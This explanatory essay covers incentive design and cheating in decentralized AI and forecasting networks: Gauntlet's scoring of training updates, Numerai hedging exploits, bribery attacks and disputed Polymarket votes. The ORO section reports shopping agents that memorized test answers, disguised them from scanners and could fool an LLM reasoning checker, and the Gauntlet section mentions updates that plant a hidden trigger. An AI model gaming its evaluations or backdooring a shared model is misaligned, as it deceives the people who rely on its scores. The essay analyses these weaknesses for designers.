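Validators may also copy each other's investment decisions. In 2026 Bittensor introduced Root Reborn, a system in which each validator on root publishes a list of subnets and its delegators' earnings go into those subnets' tokens. Yuma Group warned that validators could copy whichever list had the best returns and compete on fees until nobody could afford to do the research, according to The Tao Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn's Design*. Yuma runs a validator with more than 800,000 TAO behind it, so it has its own fees to protect. Bittensor released the system with the lists switched off and planned to enable them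 in a later upgrade.

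## Gaming scores that are measured against data

Networks can test training updates, forecasts and programs against data instead of relying on validators' opinions. Contributors can still earn points without doing useful work, because the measure never exactly matches the work the network is meant to reward.

### How Gauntlet scores a training update

Gauntlet is a scoring system for strangers who train a language model together over the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and reports a live run on Bittensor. All contributors hold the same copy of the model. In each round, they train on some text and upload an update, which is a compressed list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. Validators score the updates, and everyone then applies the same average of the best ones.

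The main test compares the model's loss before and after a small step in the direction of the update. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If θ stands for the model's current parameters, Δ for the update, β for the size of the step and D for a random sample of text, the score is

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β·Δ, D)

An update that lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.498 scores 0.002, and one that raises it to 2.510 scores −0.010. Lidin and colleagues use a smaller step to score updates than to train the model, because a single update is noisier than an average of many and larger steps gave inconsistent rankings.

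Even with small steps, a contributor's scores vary a lot from one round to the next, and validators in the live run could test only five updates per round. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank the contributors tested together. It feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, so a contributor's rating is based on its rankings over many rounds.

Uploaded updates are public, so a contributor could copy someone else's before the deadline, or register several times and submit the same update under each key. A copy lowers the loss as much as the original. To expose copying, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own text in every round, and the validator measures how much the update improves the model on that text and on random text. An update trained on the assigned text usually improves the model more on that text. A copied update was trained on other text,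 so it is equally likely to help more on the assigned text or on the random text.

The validator records +1 if the assigned text improved more and −1 if the random text did, and keeps a moving average called μ:

μ = γ × previous μ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

The setting γ determines how slowly the average changes. If an honest contributor passes 80% of these comparisons, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a copier's μ stays near zero. However, the rule doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a copier who adds a little training on the assigned text might pass as often as someone who did all the work.

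Validators also run checks that take little compute on a larger group of contributors. They confirm that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the contributor's copy of the model is still in sync with the others. For the last check, contributors send two numbers from each block of parameters, and the validator uses them to estimate how many training steps their copy has drifted. A copy that has drifted more than three steps fails. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to about 24% of its earlier value.

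A contributor's final score is μ times its rating. The validator subtracts the lowest final score from all of them, squares the results and divides the pay in proportion to the squares. Lidin and colleagues square the scores to encourage someone with ten processors to combine them into one strong entry instead of registering ten weak ones. Ten entries that each score 1 have squares that total 10, so a combined entry earns more only if it scores above √10, or about 3.2. Scores depend on rank rather than rising in proportion to computing power, so ten times the computing power may not be enough.

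Subtracting the lowest score can also give copiers some pay. Suppose an honest contributor scores 12, a copier 0 and a third participant −6. Subtraction changes the scores to 18, 6 and 0. Pay is proportional to their squares, which are 324, 36 and 0, so the copier gets 10%. Without the third participant, the copier would get nothing.

### What the training runs produced

In the first live run, contributors trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join, and each round averaged the 15 highest-scoring updates. Lidin and colleagues compared the result with a model of similar size that they trained conventionally.

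*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Covenant AI, the company behind the model, has since left Bittensor. The table compares the model with K2 (65 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion), which other organizations trained in ordinary data centers.

| Test (% correct) | First run, 1.2B | Conventional, similar size | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
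|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 51.0 | 51.0 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 71.4 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 59.2 | 58.9 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | not reported | not reported | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

The small model did about as well as its conventional counterpart but may have needed more data. Contributors could process more than the default amount of text, and Lidin and colleagues could only estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. The small model learned faster in the first half of training but lost its lead by the end. The researchers suggest that contributors may have processed extra data or tuned their settings to lower the loss immediately. Gauntlet pays for immediate improvement, which doesn't always produce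 the best final model.

Covenant-72B shows that strangers working for tokens can train a respectable large model. It roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text, though the comparison is loose because the training data differed. Llama 2 was released in 2023, so Covenant-72B is far behind the best models of 2026.

These results are less informative about how well Gauntlet catches cheats. Lidin and colleagues simulated a contributor who processed twice the usual data and one whose model was three steps behind, and the ratings separated both from an ordinary contributor. They report no simulated copier or saboteur. In the larger run, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet accepted an average of 16.9, with a maximum of 20. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filters out poor work and suspected copying, but not how many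 rejections each accounted for. Copying would have been tempting because it required none of the eight or more Nvidia B200 processors that honest contributors needed.

In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. A contributor may do harm that the score doesn't measure. For example, an update could lower the loss on ordinary text while training the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears. A contributor can also send one destructive update before its rating falls. To limit the damage, Lidin and colleagues scale all accepted updates to the same size, so that each has a fifteenth of the influence. They say this greatly reduced the effect of bad updates but give no figures. The larger run instead scaled updates relative to their median size.

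Gauntlet also relies heavily on one validator. Yuma Consensus can combine several validators' scores to set contributors' pay, but the validator with the most stake supplies the official copy of the model and the list of updates that everyone applies, so it decides whose work enters the model. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and say later versions could decentralize it. They describe validators' stake as "placed at risk", although Bittensor doesn't slash it.

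### Staking on a forecast

Numerai is a hedge fund that collects stock market predictions from outside modelers and trades on a combination of them. According to Numerai's *Staking*, modelers can take part for free, but only those who stake the company's token, NMR, influence the combination and are paid. Numerai scores each set of predictions against the market over 60 days. A modeler who stakes 1 NMR and scores 0.15 gets back 1.15 NMR. If the score is −0.15, the modeler gets back 0.85 NMR and Numerai destroys the rest.

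Numerai's modelers lose tokens when their predictions are wrong, even if they worked carefully and honestly. Numerai reasons that anyone can be right by luck, but people will risk their own money only on predictions they believe in. Numerai does the scoring itself, so modelers have to trust it. But it trades on the predictions, which gives it a reason to score them accurately, and it doesn't keep the tokens that modelers lose.

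The risk of loss is supposed to keep out people with no skill, but someone with two accounts can remove that risk. Suppose they stake S on each account and submit exactly opposite predictions. If one account scores x, the other scores −x. Let g be the gain per point of positive score and l the loss per point of negative score. The two accounts together earn

g·x·S − l·x·S = (g − l)·x·S

The pair's total is the same whichever account was right, and it is zero if gains and losses have the same rate. But if the gain rate g is 1.2, the loss rate l is 1, each account stakes 100 tokens and x is 0.1, the pair earns 2 tokens per round without any skill. The fund gets nothing in return because equal stakes on opposite predictions cancel out in its combined model.

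A bonus for the highest-ranked accounts creates the same opportunity unless the lowest-ranked accounts pay a matching penalty. Rank-based prizes can also distort forecasts when everyone has only one account. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, by Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, shows that when only the top scorer wins, even the best forecaster can gain by misreporting their beliefs, however many events the contest covers.

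### Three accounts that always added up to zero

Numerai once paid such a bonus. Its *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes an employee's investigation of an account that had led the rankings for about two months with a simple, very volatile model. Two other accounts had each staked exactly 40 NMR on the same day in October 2019. The three accounts' scores added up to zero in every round.

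The leading account grew to 167 NMR, while the others fell to 38 and 17. Together, the three grew from 120 to 222 NMR, a gain of 85% in less than six months. Numerai didn't report how much of this came from the bonus. Users had known about the trick since the bonus began, according to a participant's blog post, *What's new with the Numerai tournament and comments (April 27, 2020)* (2020).

Numerai first announced that it would ban the accounts and cancel their earnings. It then changed its mind and let the owner keep all the tokens, excluding the accounts only from the rankings and the bonus for the 100 days until the bonus ended. It explained that payments already made should be final, that users shouldn't have to guess which strategies the company would consider unacceptable, and that it was the company's job to make the rules hard to exploit.

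Numerai also noted that the owner had never evened out the three stakes. Opposite bets cancel only while the stakes are equal. Suppose two accounts start with equal stakes, and each round moves them 5% in opposite directions. If the same account wins ten rounds in a row, its stake grows by 63% and the other shrinks by 40%, so the pair gains 11%. If they take turns winning, the pair loses about 1%. An owner who doesn't even out the stakes still gets the bonus as free money, but is also betting that the same account will keep winning.

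Numerai's *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* scheduled the end of the bonus for September 9, 2020, and gave its vulnerability to such attacks as a main reason. Gains and losses were both limited to 25% of the stake. Numerai also introduced a score that pays modelers for what they add to the combined model, so that good, original work could earn more without the bonus.

The limits on gains and losses in Numerai's main tournament are unequal again. In rounds opened since November 6, 2026, a modeler can gain up to 200% of the stake but lose no more than 100%. Opposite bets still cancel as long as neither score exceeds 1. But if the scores are 1.5 and −1.5, one account gains 150% and the other loses only 100%, so together they gain 50% of one stake.

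Numerai doesn't discuss this possibility, and its value depends on how often scores get that high. Under the new formula, a score is 8 times one measure of accuracy plus 32 times a measure of what the predictions add to the combined model. Values of 0.05 and 0.02 would be enough (0.4 + 0.64 = 1.04). A hedger would choose a volatile model to reach such scores more often, as the owner of the three accounts did.

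Another new rule works against hedging. From November 14, 2026, Numerai planned to reduce gains, but not losses, for models whose predictions change a lot between rounds. At twice the permitted amount of change, a modeler would keep only 54% of a gain. At that rate, a pair of opposite accounts would lose money whenever its scores stayed within the limits. A model with no history would keep only about 0.025% of a gain, so a new account couldn't hedge profitably right away. Its owner could avoid both restrictions by submitting steady predictions without a stake until the account had a history.

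Numerai has also changed how much of a possible loss the stake covers. *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* explains that in Signals, a second tournament in which modelers bring their own data, the same tokens could back as many as 64 overlapping rounds. A modeler could lose 3.5% of the stake in each round, so the possible losses added up to 224% of it. The main tournament adopted a new system in August 2026, in which modelers lock up separate tokens for every round. Signals hadn't yet switched in early December, and Numerai still limits both gains and losses there to 3.5%.

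### Programs written for the test

Contests for computer programs have a different weakness, because a contributor who knows the test questions can supply the answers without solving anything. ORO runs a Bittensor subnet that pays for software agents that shop online. *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, a post by Schilbe from May 2026 or earlier, reported that within weeks, agents that didn't shop had taken over the rankings. They recognized the public test questions and returned stored answers, which scored above 90%.

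ORO began scanning submitted programs for stored answers and known patterns of cheating, and contributors responded by disguising the answers. Schilbe didn't blame them, since their task was to get the highest score, and they had done so. He concluded that detection alone would always lag behind the cheating, because both the questions and the agents' code were public.

ORO therefore split the contest into two stages. Agents first answer the public questions and must reach a threshold based on the last winner's score. Those that qualify then answer new questions that neither contributors nor validators have seen, and the highest score wins the pay. The new questions cover the same kinds of shopping, so an agent that can find a red speaker under $50 should also find a blue charger under $30, but stored answers are useless. ORO repeats the contest daily. It also has a language model read each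 agent's reasoning and lower the score if the reasoning looks empty or fake.

Schilbe reports that in the first three contests, agents that did well on the public questions also did well on the hidden ones, and that during the contests ORO removed some agents that had stored answers. He gives no scores. The language model is the weaker of the two defenses because an agent can produce convincing reasoning unrelated to how it found the answer.

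An exploit can hurt everyone on a subnet until the operator fixes its test. In *Dealing with Subnet Exploits*, Crucible Labs, a company that runs a validator, says that an owner who confirms an exploit should pause registration. According to Crucible Labs, this stops pay for everyone on the subnet, including contributors who did nothing wrong. If the owner dismissed good evidence of an exploit, Crucible Labs would withdraw its support from the whole subnet.

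### Luck, copies and the people who keep the secret

A short hidden test can still reward the wrong entry. Schilbe's description mentions 30 hidden questions. An agent that can solve 55% of such questions will solve at least 20 of 30 by luck in about 13.5% of contests. If someone enters ten variants of that agent whose results vary independently, the chance that at least one will score that high is 77%. When only the winner gets paid, entering many variants can be more profitable than building a better agent.

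Macrocosmos, a company that operates several subnets, deals with this in contests on its subnet Apex. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex*, entrants in one contest in late 2026 submitted programs to control a simulated robot gripper assembling parts on a board. Each submission costs $10, with a limit of four a day per key. For every round, normally once a day, Macrocosmos generates 64 new test situations from random numbers that the programs never receive. All programs in a round face the same situations.

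The current leader also has to face them, so a program that won by luck will probably lose its advantage in the next round. This rule also makes it hard to win by copying. Macrocosmos publishes each program a day after evaluating it so that others can improve on it, but a challenger has to beat the leader's new score by more than 1%, so an exact copy, which gets the same score as the original, can't take the lead. The leader's pay also shrinks the longer nobody beats it.

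New test situations don't prevent contributors from specializing in a narrow kind of problem. When Macrocosmos changed its contest so that the goals often shifted during assembly, the leading program's score fell from 0.490 to 0.213. Macrocosmos says programs with a fixed plan lose most of the credit for the hardest steps. It also changed the weights of the steps, which may explain some of the drop.

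Macrocosmos' release notes also describe faults in the scoring. In one version, no program could complete one of the seven kinds of step through its own actions, and a rounding error kept two others from appearing. Contributors could not earn anything for working on those steps. Macrocosmos' earlier article *SN1, Apex* had warned that more complex scoring is more likely to attract exploits.

When a service has real customers, tests must be hard to tell apart from customer requests. TAO Daily's *Synthetic data and anti-cheat solutions* explains that validators rely on invented requests when a subnet has few customers. Mixing in real requests makes the tests harder to spot, but real requests seldom come with a known right answer.

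Someone also has to write the hidden questions and keep them secret. Schilbe warns that validators can collude with contributors, so ORO hides the questions from validators too, but ORO itself could still leak them. On Apex, programs run on the subnet's own platform, and validators collect the scores from it. Having many validators adds little protection if they all report the same operator's results.

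### Letting contributors test one another

Fixed questions go out of date, so some subnets pay contributors to produce new ones. BitMind (2024) runs a subnet for detecting images and videos made by AI. Some contributors submit detectors, and others submit synthetic media meant to fool them, which keeps the test current. The network can label this media as fake because contributors generated it, so the right answer is known.

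*Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks* (Quinque, Brady and Cruz, 2026) proposes a similar contest for tasks with no right answer. In each round, a validator or a contributor, chosen with equal probability, answers a question. A group of other contributors then guesses whether a validator or a contributor wrote the answer. Each round is worth one point. If seven of ten guessers are right, each of the seven gets 0.1 and the author of the answer gets the remaining 0.3. The network doesn't pay out points won by validators.

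Contributors earn the most as authors when no guesser can tell their answers from a validator's. Validators get more time, tools or information, so their answers should stay hard to match. The game doesn't require a definition of quality, but it only measures resemblance to the validators' answers, so it is only as good as those answers. Guessers can also rely on superficial habits such as formatting, and authors would then learn to imitate those instead of the substance.

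Quinque and colleagues, who work at Macrocosmos, conclude that groups of colluding contributors would break up because outsiders earn more. But they miscalculate how much a group gains by knowing that none of its members wrote an answer. They calculate that if half of all contributors collude and each can normally identify the author 80% of the time, the group's accuracy on such answers would be 81.5%. But knowing that no member wrote the answer wouldn't change any of the group's guesses, so its accuracy would still be 80%.

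### When a deposit adds something

A deposit would not have stopped the agents that memorized ORO's questions. They passed the test, so they would have recovered their deposits and been paid. Once the questions are hidden, the same agents score badly and earn nothing, with or without a deposit. If a network can test all of a contributor's work on new data before paying for it, losing the pay is usually a sufficient penalty.

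Charging for entry discourages people from submitting weak programs in the hope of a lucky win. If a weak program has a probability q of winning a prize R, entering it loses money on average when the fee exceeds q·R. With a $1,000 prize, a $10 fee deters entries with less than a 1% chance of winning. Confiscating a deposit from every loser would also discourage careless entries, but in a contest with one winner, most honest contributors would lose their deposits too. With a modest fee, contributors know in advance what they will pay.

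The case for requiring a deposit is strongest for forecasts. Results are so noisy that even a year of good predictions may be luck, and a contributor with nothing at stake can't earn less than zero. In the formula for opposite predictions, l would then be 0, and a pair of accounts would earn g·x·S in every round. A network can make losses as large as gains only if contributors deposit a stake that it can take away.

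The stake must also stay locked until the outcome is known. Numerai holds it for the whole scoring period. Bittensor's optional deposit unlocks as contributors earn, so it could be released long before a trading strategy with small, steady gains collapses. A subnet that pays for such strategies would have to hold back some of the pay, or keep a deposit locked, for long enough to include a crash.

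In joint training, a deposit could help against someone who wants to damage the model and doesn't care about the pay. It would make each attempt more expensive if validators could recognize the harmful update and distinguish it from an honest mistake. If the update had passed Gauntlet's tests, validators would need other evidence to justify taking the deposit.

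## Collusion, bribery and concentrated stake

Yuma Consensus protects honest contributors only while honest validators hold at least half of a subnet's stake. In the earlier example, a cartel with 60% of the stake took nearly everything. Someone can control a majority by owning the stake, colluding with other holders or paying them.

### How few wallets make a majority

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured how concentrated Bittensor's stake was. They collected 6.66 million daily records from all 64 subnets active at the time, covering 121,567 wallets between March 2023 and February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a 51% majority.

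These percentages exaggerate the concentration of votes, because most wallets belonged to contributors, who don't vote. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%. Some subnets in the study also had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, far more than the usual 256 places, so the counts must combine participants from different dates. In the snapshots for single dates, which are more informative, the median share of wallets needed for a majority was 1% to 2%, or three to five wallets on a subnet with 256 places.

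Five wallets may belong to one person, or to five companies that vote with other people's tokens and whose delegators can leave if they dislike the result. Concentration was lower on subnets that were older or had more participants.

Lui and Sun also calculated the correlations between stake, pay and performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

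| Correlation between | Validators | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and pay | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and pay | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. For validators, the first row mostly reflects the payment formula, which multiplies by stake. The formula for contributors' pay ignores their own stake, so high pay may instead lead to high stake, as successful contributors leave their earnings staked.

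"Performance" in this study means the network's own trust scores, which measure agreement with validators. If a cartel controlled a subnet, the contributors it favored would have high trust scores. The correlations therefore can't show whether good work was paid well.

The data end on February 12, 2025, the day before Bittensor gave each subnet its own token and changed how it counts stake. No comparable study of the redesigned network seems to exist. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in Bittensor.

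### A bribe that costs nothing when it works

An attacker can control a vote without owning a majority of the stake. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes a bribe that the attacker doesn't have to pay if it succeeds. He credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

Suppose token holders vote on whether a contributor's answer came from the promised model. It didn't, so the right verdict is "fake". Everyone who votes with the majority earns P = 10 tokens, and everyone else earns nothing. The contributor promises 11 tokens to each person who votes "genuine", but only if the majority votes "fake".

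| Your vote | Most others vote "fake" | Most others vote "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fake" | 10 | 0 |
| "Genuine", without the bribe | 0 | 10 |
| "Genuine", with the bribe | 11 | 10 |

With the bribe on offer, voting "genuine" pays more however the others vote, so even a voter who is certain the bribe will fail should accept it. If everyone reasons this way, "genuine" wins unanimously and the contributor owes nothing.

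The promise has to be believable, but a program on a blockchain can hold the money and pay it out automatically. With 1,000 voters, the contributor locks up 11,000 tokens and gets them all back.

Deposits increase the capital an attacker needs, but they don't make a successful attack more expensive, because the attacker still gets everything back. If voters in the minority lose 500 tokens each, the promised bribe has to exceed 510 tokens per voter, and the attacker has to lock up more than 510,000 tokens to cover 1,000 voters. Buterin suggests that networks might have to assume that nobody with that much capital will attack.

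He also considers whether voters could exploit the briber. As a group, they would earn the most if 51% voted "fake" and 49% voted "genuine", because the majority would collect the reward and the minority the bribe. But each person in the 51% would gain by switching to "genuine", so the split is unstable.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that simple majority votes may be somewhat resistant to the attack. One possible obstacle is a rival bribe from someone who would lose money from a "genuine" verdict. That person can promise 11 tokens to those who vote "fake" if "genuine" wins. Voters then earn the most by voting with the minority, and one of the two bribers has to pay.

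The attack could also work under Bittensor's formula. In the earlier example, contributor B deserved a score of 0.2. A small validator that normally earns 10 TAO per cycle would keep only about 2 if it scored B at 1 while the others scored honestly. B could promise it 8.1 TAO in that case, bringing its total to about 10.1. B wouldn't need to promise anything if validators with most of the stake also scored B at 1, because the small validator would then earn its usual 10 by doing the same and about 2 by scoring honestly. Commit-reveal wouldn't prevent this, since the chain eventually publishes the scores and B could pay afterwards. No one seems to have publicly reported such a bribe on Bittensor.

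*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) shows that programs of this kind are practical. The researchers built three bribery markets for Ethereum's validators, including one that pays validators to leave so that the attacker's share of the remaining stake grows. They calculated an optimal bribe of 9.23 ETH per validator, or about $34,000. Validators who accept it keep their deposits, because leaving is not an offense.

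### Why spreading stake can make bribery cheaper

Token holders have a reason to refuse bribes if corruption would make their tokens worth less. The economist Eric Budish used this loss to set a limit on the cost of bribing the miners who secure a blockchain. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that the real cost can be much lower, because a small participant hardly affects whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the damage.

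The same reasoning applies to stake. Suppose 1,000 people hold equal stakes worth $100 million in total, and a corrupt verdict would halve the token's price. Each would lose $50,000. But if one person's vote changes the probability of that verdict by only 0.1 percentage points, accepting a bribe costs them $50 on average. An attacker could buy 501 votes for a little over $25,000. A single owner of the same 501 stakes would lose about $25 million, so they would demand at least that much.

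A few large holders can easily agree on a corrupt verdict but have a lot to lose from it. Thousands of small holders are harder to organize, but a public bribe doesn't require them to talk to one another.

### Two disputed votes on Polymarket

Polymarket, a betting site, has used token votes to settle some of its largest disputes. After an event, someone proposes the result and posts a bond, typically $750. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it during a waiting period. If a dispute continues, holders of a separate token, UMA, vote on the result. Votes stay secret until the poll closes, and voters in the minority then pay a fine.

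Most proposals never reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or 1%. Many disputes are routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended with the proposal ruled too early.

In March 2025, bettors had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The two countries had not signed anything, but UMA's voters settled the market as "yes". *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025) quotes a claim that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of all votes. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* instead focuses on an account called BornTooLate.eth, which had about 1.3 million tokens and voted "yes".

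UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack. They said Polymarket published its clarification of the rules after voters had sealed their votes. Polymarket called the result unacceptable and promised better monitoring. A quarter of the votes could not have decided the result alone. If UMA's usual 65% threshold applied, holders of at least another 40% must have voted the same way, whether from conviction, private interest or fear of the fine.

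The largest winner made about $55,000, while BornTooLate.eth's tokens would have cost over $2 million to buy. But voters keep their tokens after voting, so an attacker with $2 million in tokens who wins $55,000 on a bet comes out ahead unless the token's price falls by more than 2.75%.

The second dispute was over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July 2025. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black blazer, a collared shirt and matching trousers. According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, "yes" bettors argued that the rules depended on media reports, most of which had called the outfit a suit. "No" bettors replied that the jacket was unusual, that he wore no tie, and that UMA had ruled against a similar outfit in May.

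UMA's voters rejected "yes" in three votes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. "Yes" received 7.26%, then 6.00%, then 5.44%. Trading in the market totaled $242 million, more than half of it in the last six days, when bettors were in effect betting on the vote.

Critics accused large holders of fixing the result. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported that the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens cast in an average vote, and that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million. It also reported no proof of manipulation. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, told DL News that holders want their token to gain value and that a rigged system would make it worthless.

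A 93% majority doesn't prove that voters sincerely thought the outfit wasn't a suit. They may have, but they would have voted the same way if they only wanted to avoid a fine. After the ruling in May, everyone knew which answer the others would probably choose, and UMA fines voters who end up in the minority. A prominent bettor quoted in *'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds* made this objection, which applies to every rule that pays for agreement.

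UMA has since introduced a version of its system that lets the site asking a question restrict who proposes answers, according to Nechepurenko. This may reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't change who votes. Disputes over wording have continued. In December 2025, token holders voted on whether a limited test counted as the launch of Polymarket's own US site, a question on which traders had bet more than $59 million (Bloomberg, *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself*, 2025). *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. A July 2026 lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's process for settling bets is open to manipulation (Vigna, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, 2026).

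### Comparing the profit with the stake

Liu and colleagues work out how much stake a vote needs. Let π be the most that an attacker could gain from a false verdict, α the share of votes needed to impose it, and W the total stake voting. An attacker has to put α·W at risk, so the attack doesn't pay if

α·W ≥ π

With a 65% threshold, a market in which someone could gain $1 million needs about $1.54 million in stake. In 24 of 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, the required stake exceeded the total stake of all UMA voters when the value of open bets was used as an upper limit on the gain.

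The condition is harder to meet when the same stake decides several votes. Suppose voters have $10 million staked in total and ten markets each offer an attacker $1 million. Each market alone requires $1.54 million in stake, so each looks safe when considered separately. But an attacker with $6.5 million in stake could corrupt all ten, gain $10 million and lose at most $6.5 million. Liu and colleagues therefore require that the voters' combined stake cover the sum of the requirements, here $15.4 million. Bittensor's root validators also use the same stake on many subnets, but the chain has no such requirement.

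Voters' rewards also need to cover the cost of checking the evidence. In simulations based on Polymarket's history, a total reward of $120 was enough for 99% of the markets that had sufficient stake, assuming that checking costs a voter $1 on average. The reward can be this small because one or a few large voters often supply all the stake required. The cheapest way to secure a vote may therefore leave the decision to very few people. The model also assumes that every voter checks the evidence, so it leaves out the lazy verifiers discussed earlier.

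All of this depends on the attacker losing the stake. UMA's rules can't take it from a successful majority, because they define the majority's answer as correct. The proposed design makes an outside reviewer the final judge. Anyone can post a bond and appeal, and if the reviewer finds that the majority lied, the network slashes those voters and compensates the victims, but the original payout stands. The guarantee assumes that someone always appeals a false verdict and that the reviewer always recognizes it as false.

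### Why code can't convict a majority

Yuma Consensus can't distinguish a cartel from an honest minority, and *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) explains that no program can do so from the votes alone. If 80% of voters say B and 20% say A, the 20% may be lying, or an attacker may have bribed the 80%. The ledger looks the same in both cases, so only an outsider can decide whom to punish.

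Slashing everyone who disagrees with the verdict lets a cartel with 60% of the stake take deposits from the honest 40% and increase its share for the next vote.

Some offenses do leave proof, such as signatures on two conflicting histories of a blockchain. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Eric Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden (2024) examine whether a protocol can make attacks that confirm two such histories expensive for the attacker without reducing the value of honest participants' tokens. Slashing can do this because it takes stake only from those who signed both histories.

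These results depend on how reliably the network delivers messages and how much the attacker owns. If messages arrive within a known time and honest stakers stay online, a slashing protocol can make the attack expensive for anyone with less than two thirds of the stake. If messages can be delayed unpredictably, no protocol can make it expensive for an attacker with a third or more, who may be able to withdraw the stake before the evidence arrives. If honest participants may also go offline without notice, even prompt message delivery is not enough to make the attack expensive for someone with half of the resources.

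These results favor slashing, but they concern validators who sign contradictory statements. A validator who gives a bad summary a high score has signed only one statement, and nothing on the chain contradicts it. Exact re-execution comes closer to providing such evidence, because outsiders could use it to prove to one another that a committee had lied. However, a contract that accepts the committee's verdict would still slash the wrong party.

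### Splitting the token

Users can punish a corrupt majority by abandoning its version of the network. Buterin's voting rule includes a way to do this. Voters who agree with the majority normally earn 1 token. For an hour after the vote, anyone can deposit 50 tokens to raise an alarm, which splits the system into two branches, each with its own token and verdict.

On the branch with the true verdict, whoever raised the alarm gains 50 tokens, truthful voters earn 5 each, and false voters lose 10 each. A voter who expects everyone else to lie can therefore earn 55 tokens by telling the truth and raising the alarm, compared with 1 for joining the lie. If users reliably choose the true branch, honest voting is the only equilibrium. A briber would also have to compensate voters for their losses on that branch, so a successful bribe would no longer be free.

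Machines and inattentive users can follow whichever token has the higher market price. Liars hold a larger share of the tokens on the false branch, so people who need truthful answers should value those tokens less. An attacker who has bought a majority of the original tokens ends up with most of the supply of a token that few people want.

EigenLayer's developers proposed a similar penalty in 2024 for their token, EIGEN. They distinguish faults that code can prove from faults that it can't but that any reasonable observer would recognize, such as a price service reporting that a bitcoin costs one dollar. A challenger can pay to create a new version of the token that excludes the accused stakers' holdings, and the cost discourages false alarms. Users and services then decide which version to accept. A second token wraps the one that can split, so people who only trade or lend EIGEN don't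 have to follow every dispute.

Splitting depends on observers agreeing, so it would work for an absurd price but not for the dispute over Zelenskyy's jacket. If the community divides evenly, both versions may survive, and the penalty then depends on which one is more popular. Splitting also takes a lot of attention, and Buterin would reserve it for rare cases while ordinary votes settle the rest. Users couldn't choose a branch for every output in a network that scores thousands an hour.

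A split also can't duplicate property that exists outside the token. If UMA's token split over a bet, there would still be only one pool of dollars to pay the winners. Similarly, a split on Bittensor could cancel a cheater's remaining tokens but not recover those already sold for dollars.

### Ranking rules and friends

Designers have tried to find voting rules that nobody can gain by manipulating. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys rules for groups whose members evaluate one another and compete for a prize. Most of these rules are designed to be impartial, meaning that your vote can't affect your own chance of winning.

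Even this is difficult. Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin proved that if each person nominates one other person for a single prize, no impartial rule, meaning one where your nomination can't affect whether you win, can always choose someone whom everybody else nominated and never choose someone whom nobody nominated. Suppose there are three people, and Ann nominates Bob, Bob nominates Carl, and Carl nominates Ann. Someone has to win, say Ann. If Ann had nominated Carl instead, Carl would have had both of the others' nominations and would have to win, so Ann's own nomination affects whether she wins. The same argument works if Bob or Carl wins.

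Designers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the winner partly at random or by allowing the number of prizes to vary. For example, they can divide people into two groups, have each group pick a winner from the other, and toss a coin between the two winners. Nobody can then improve their own chances by lying, but they can still lie to help a friend in the other group.

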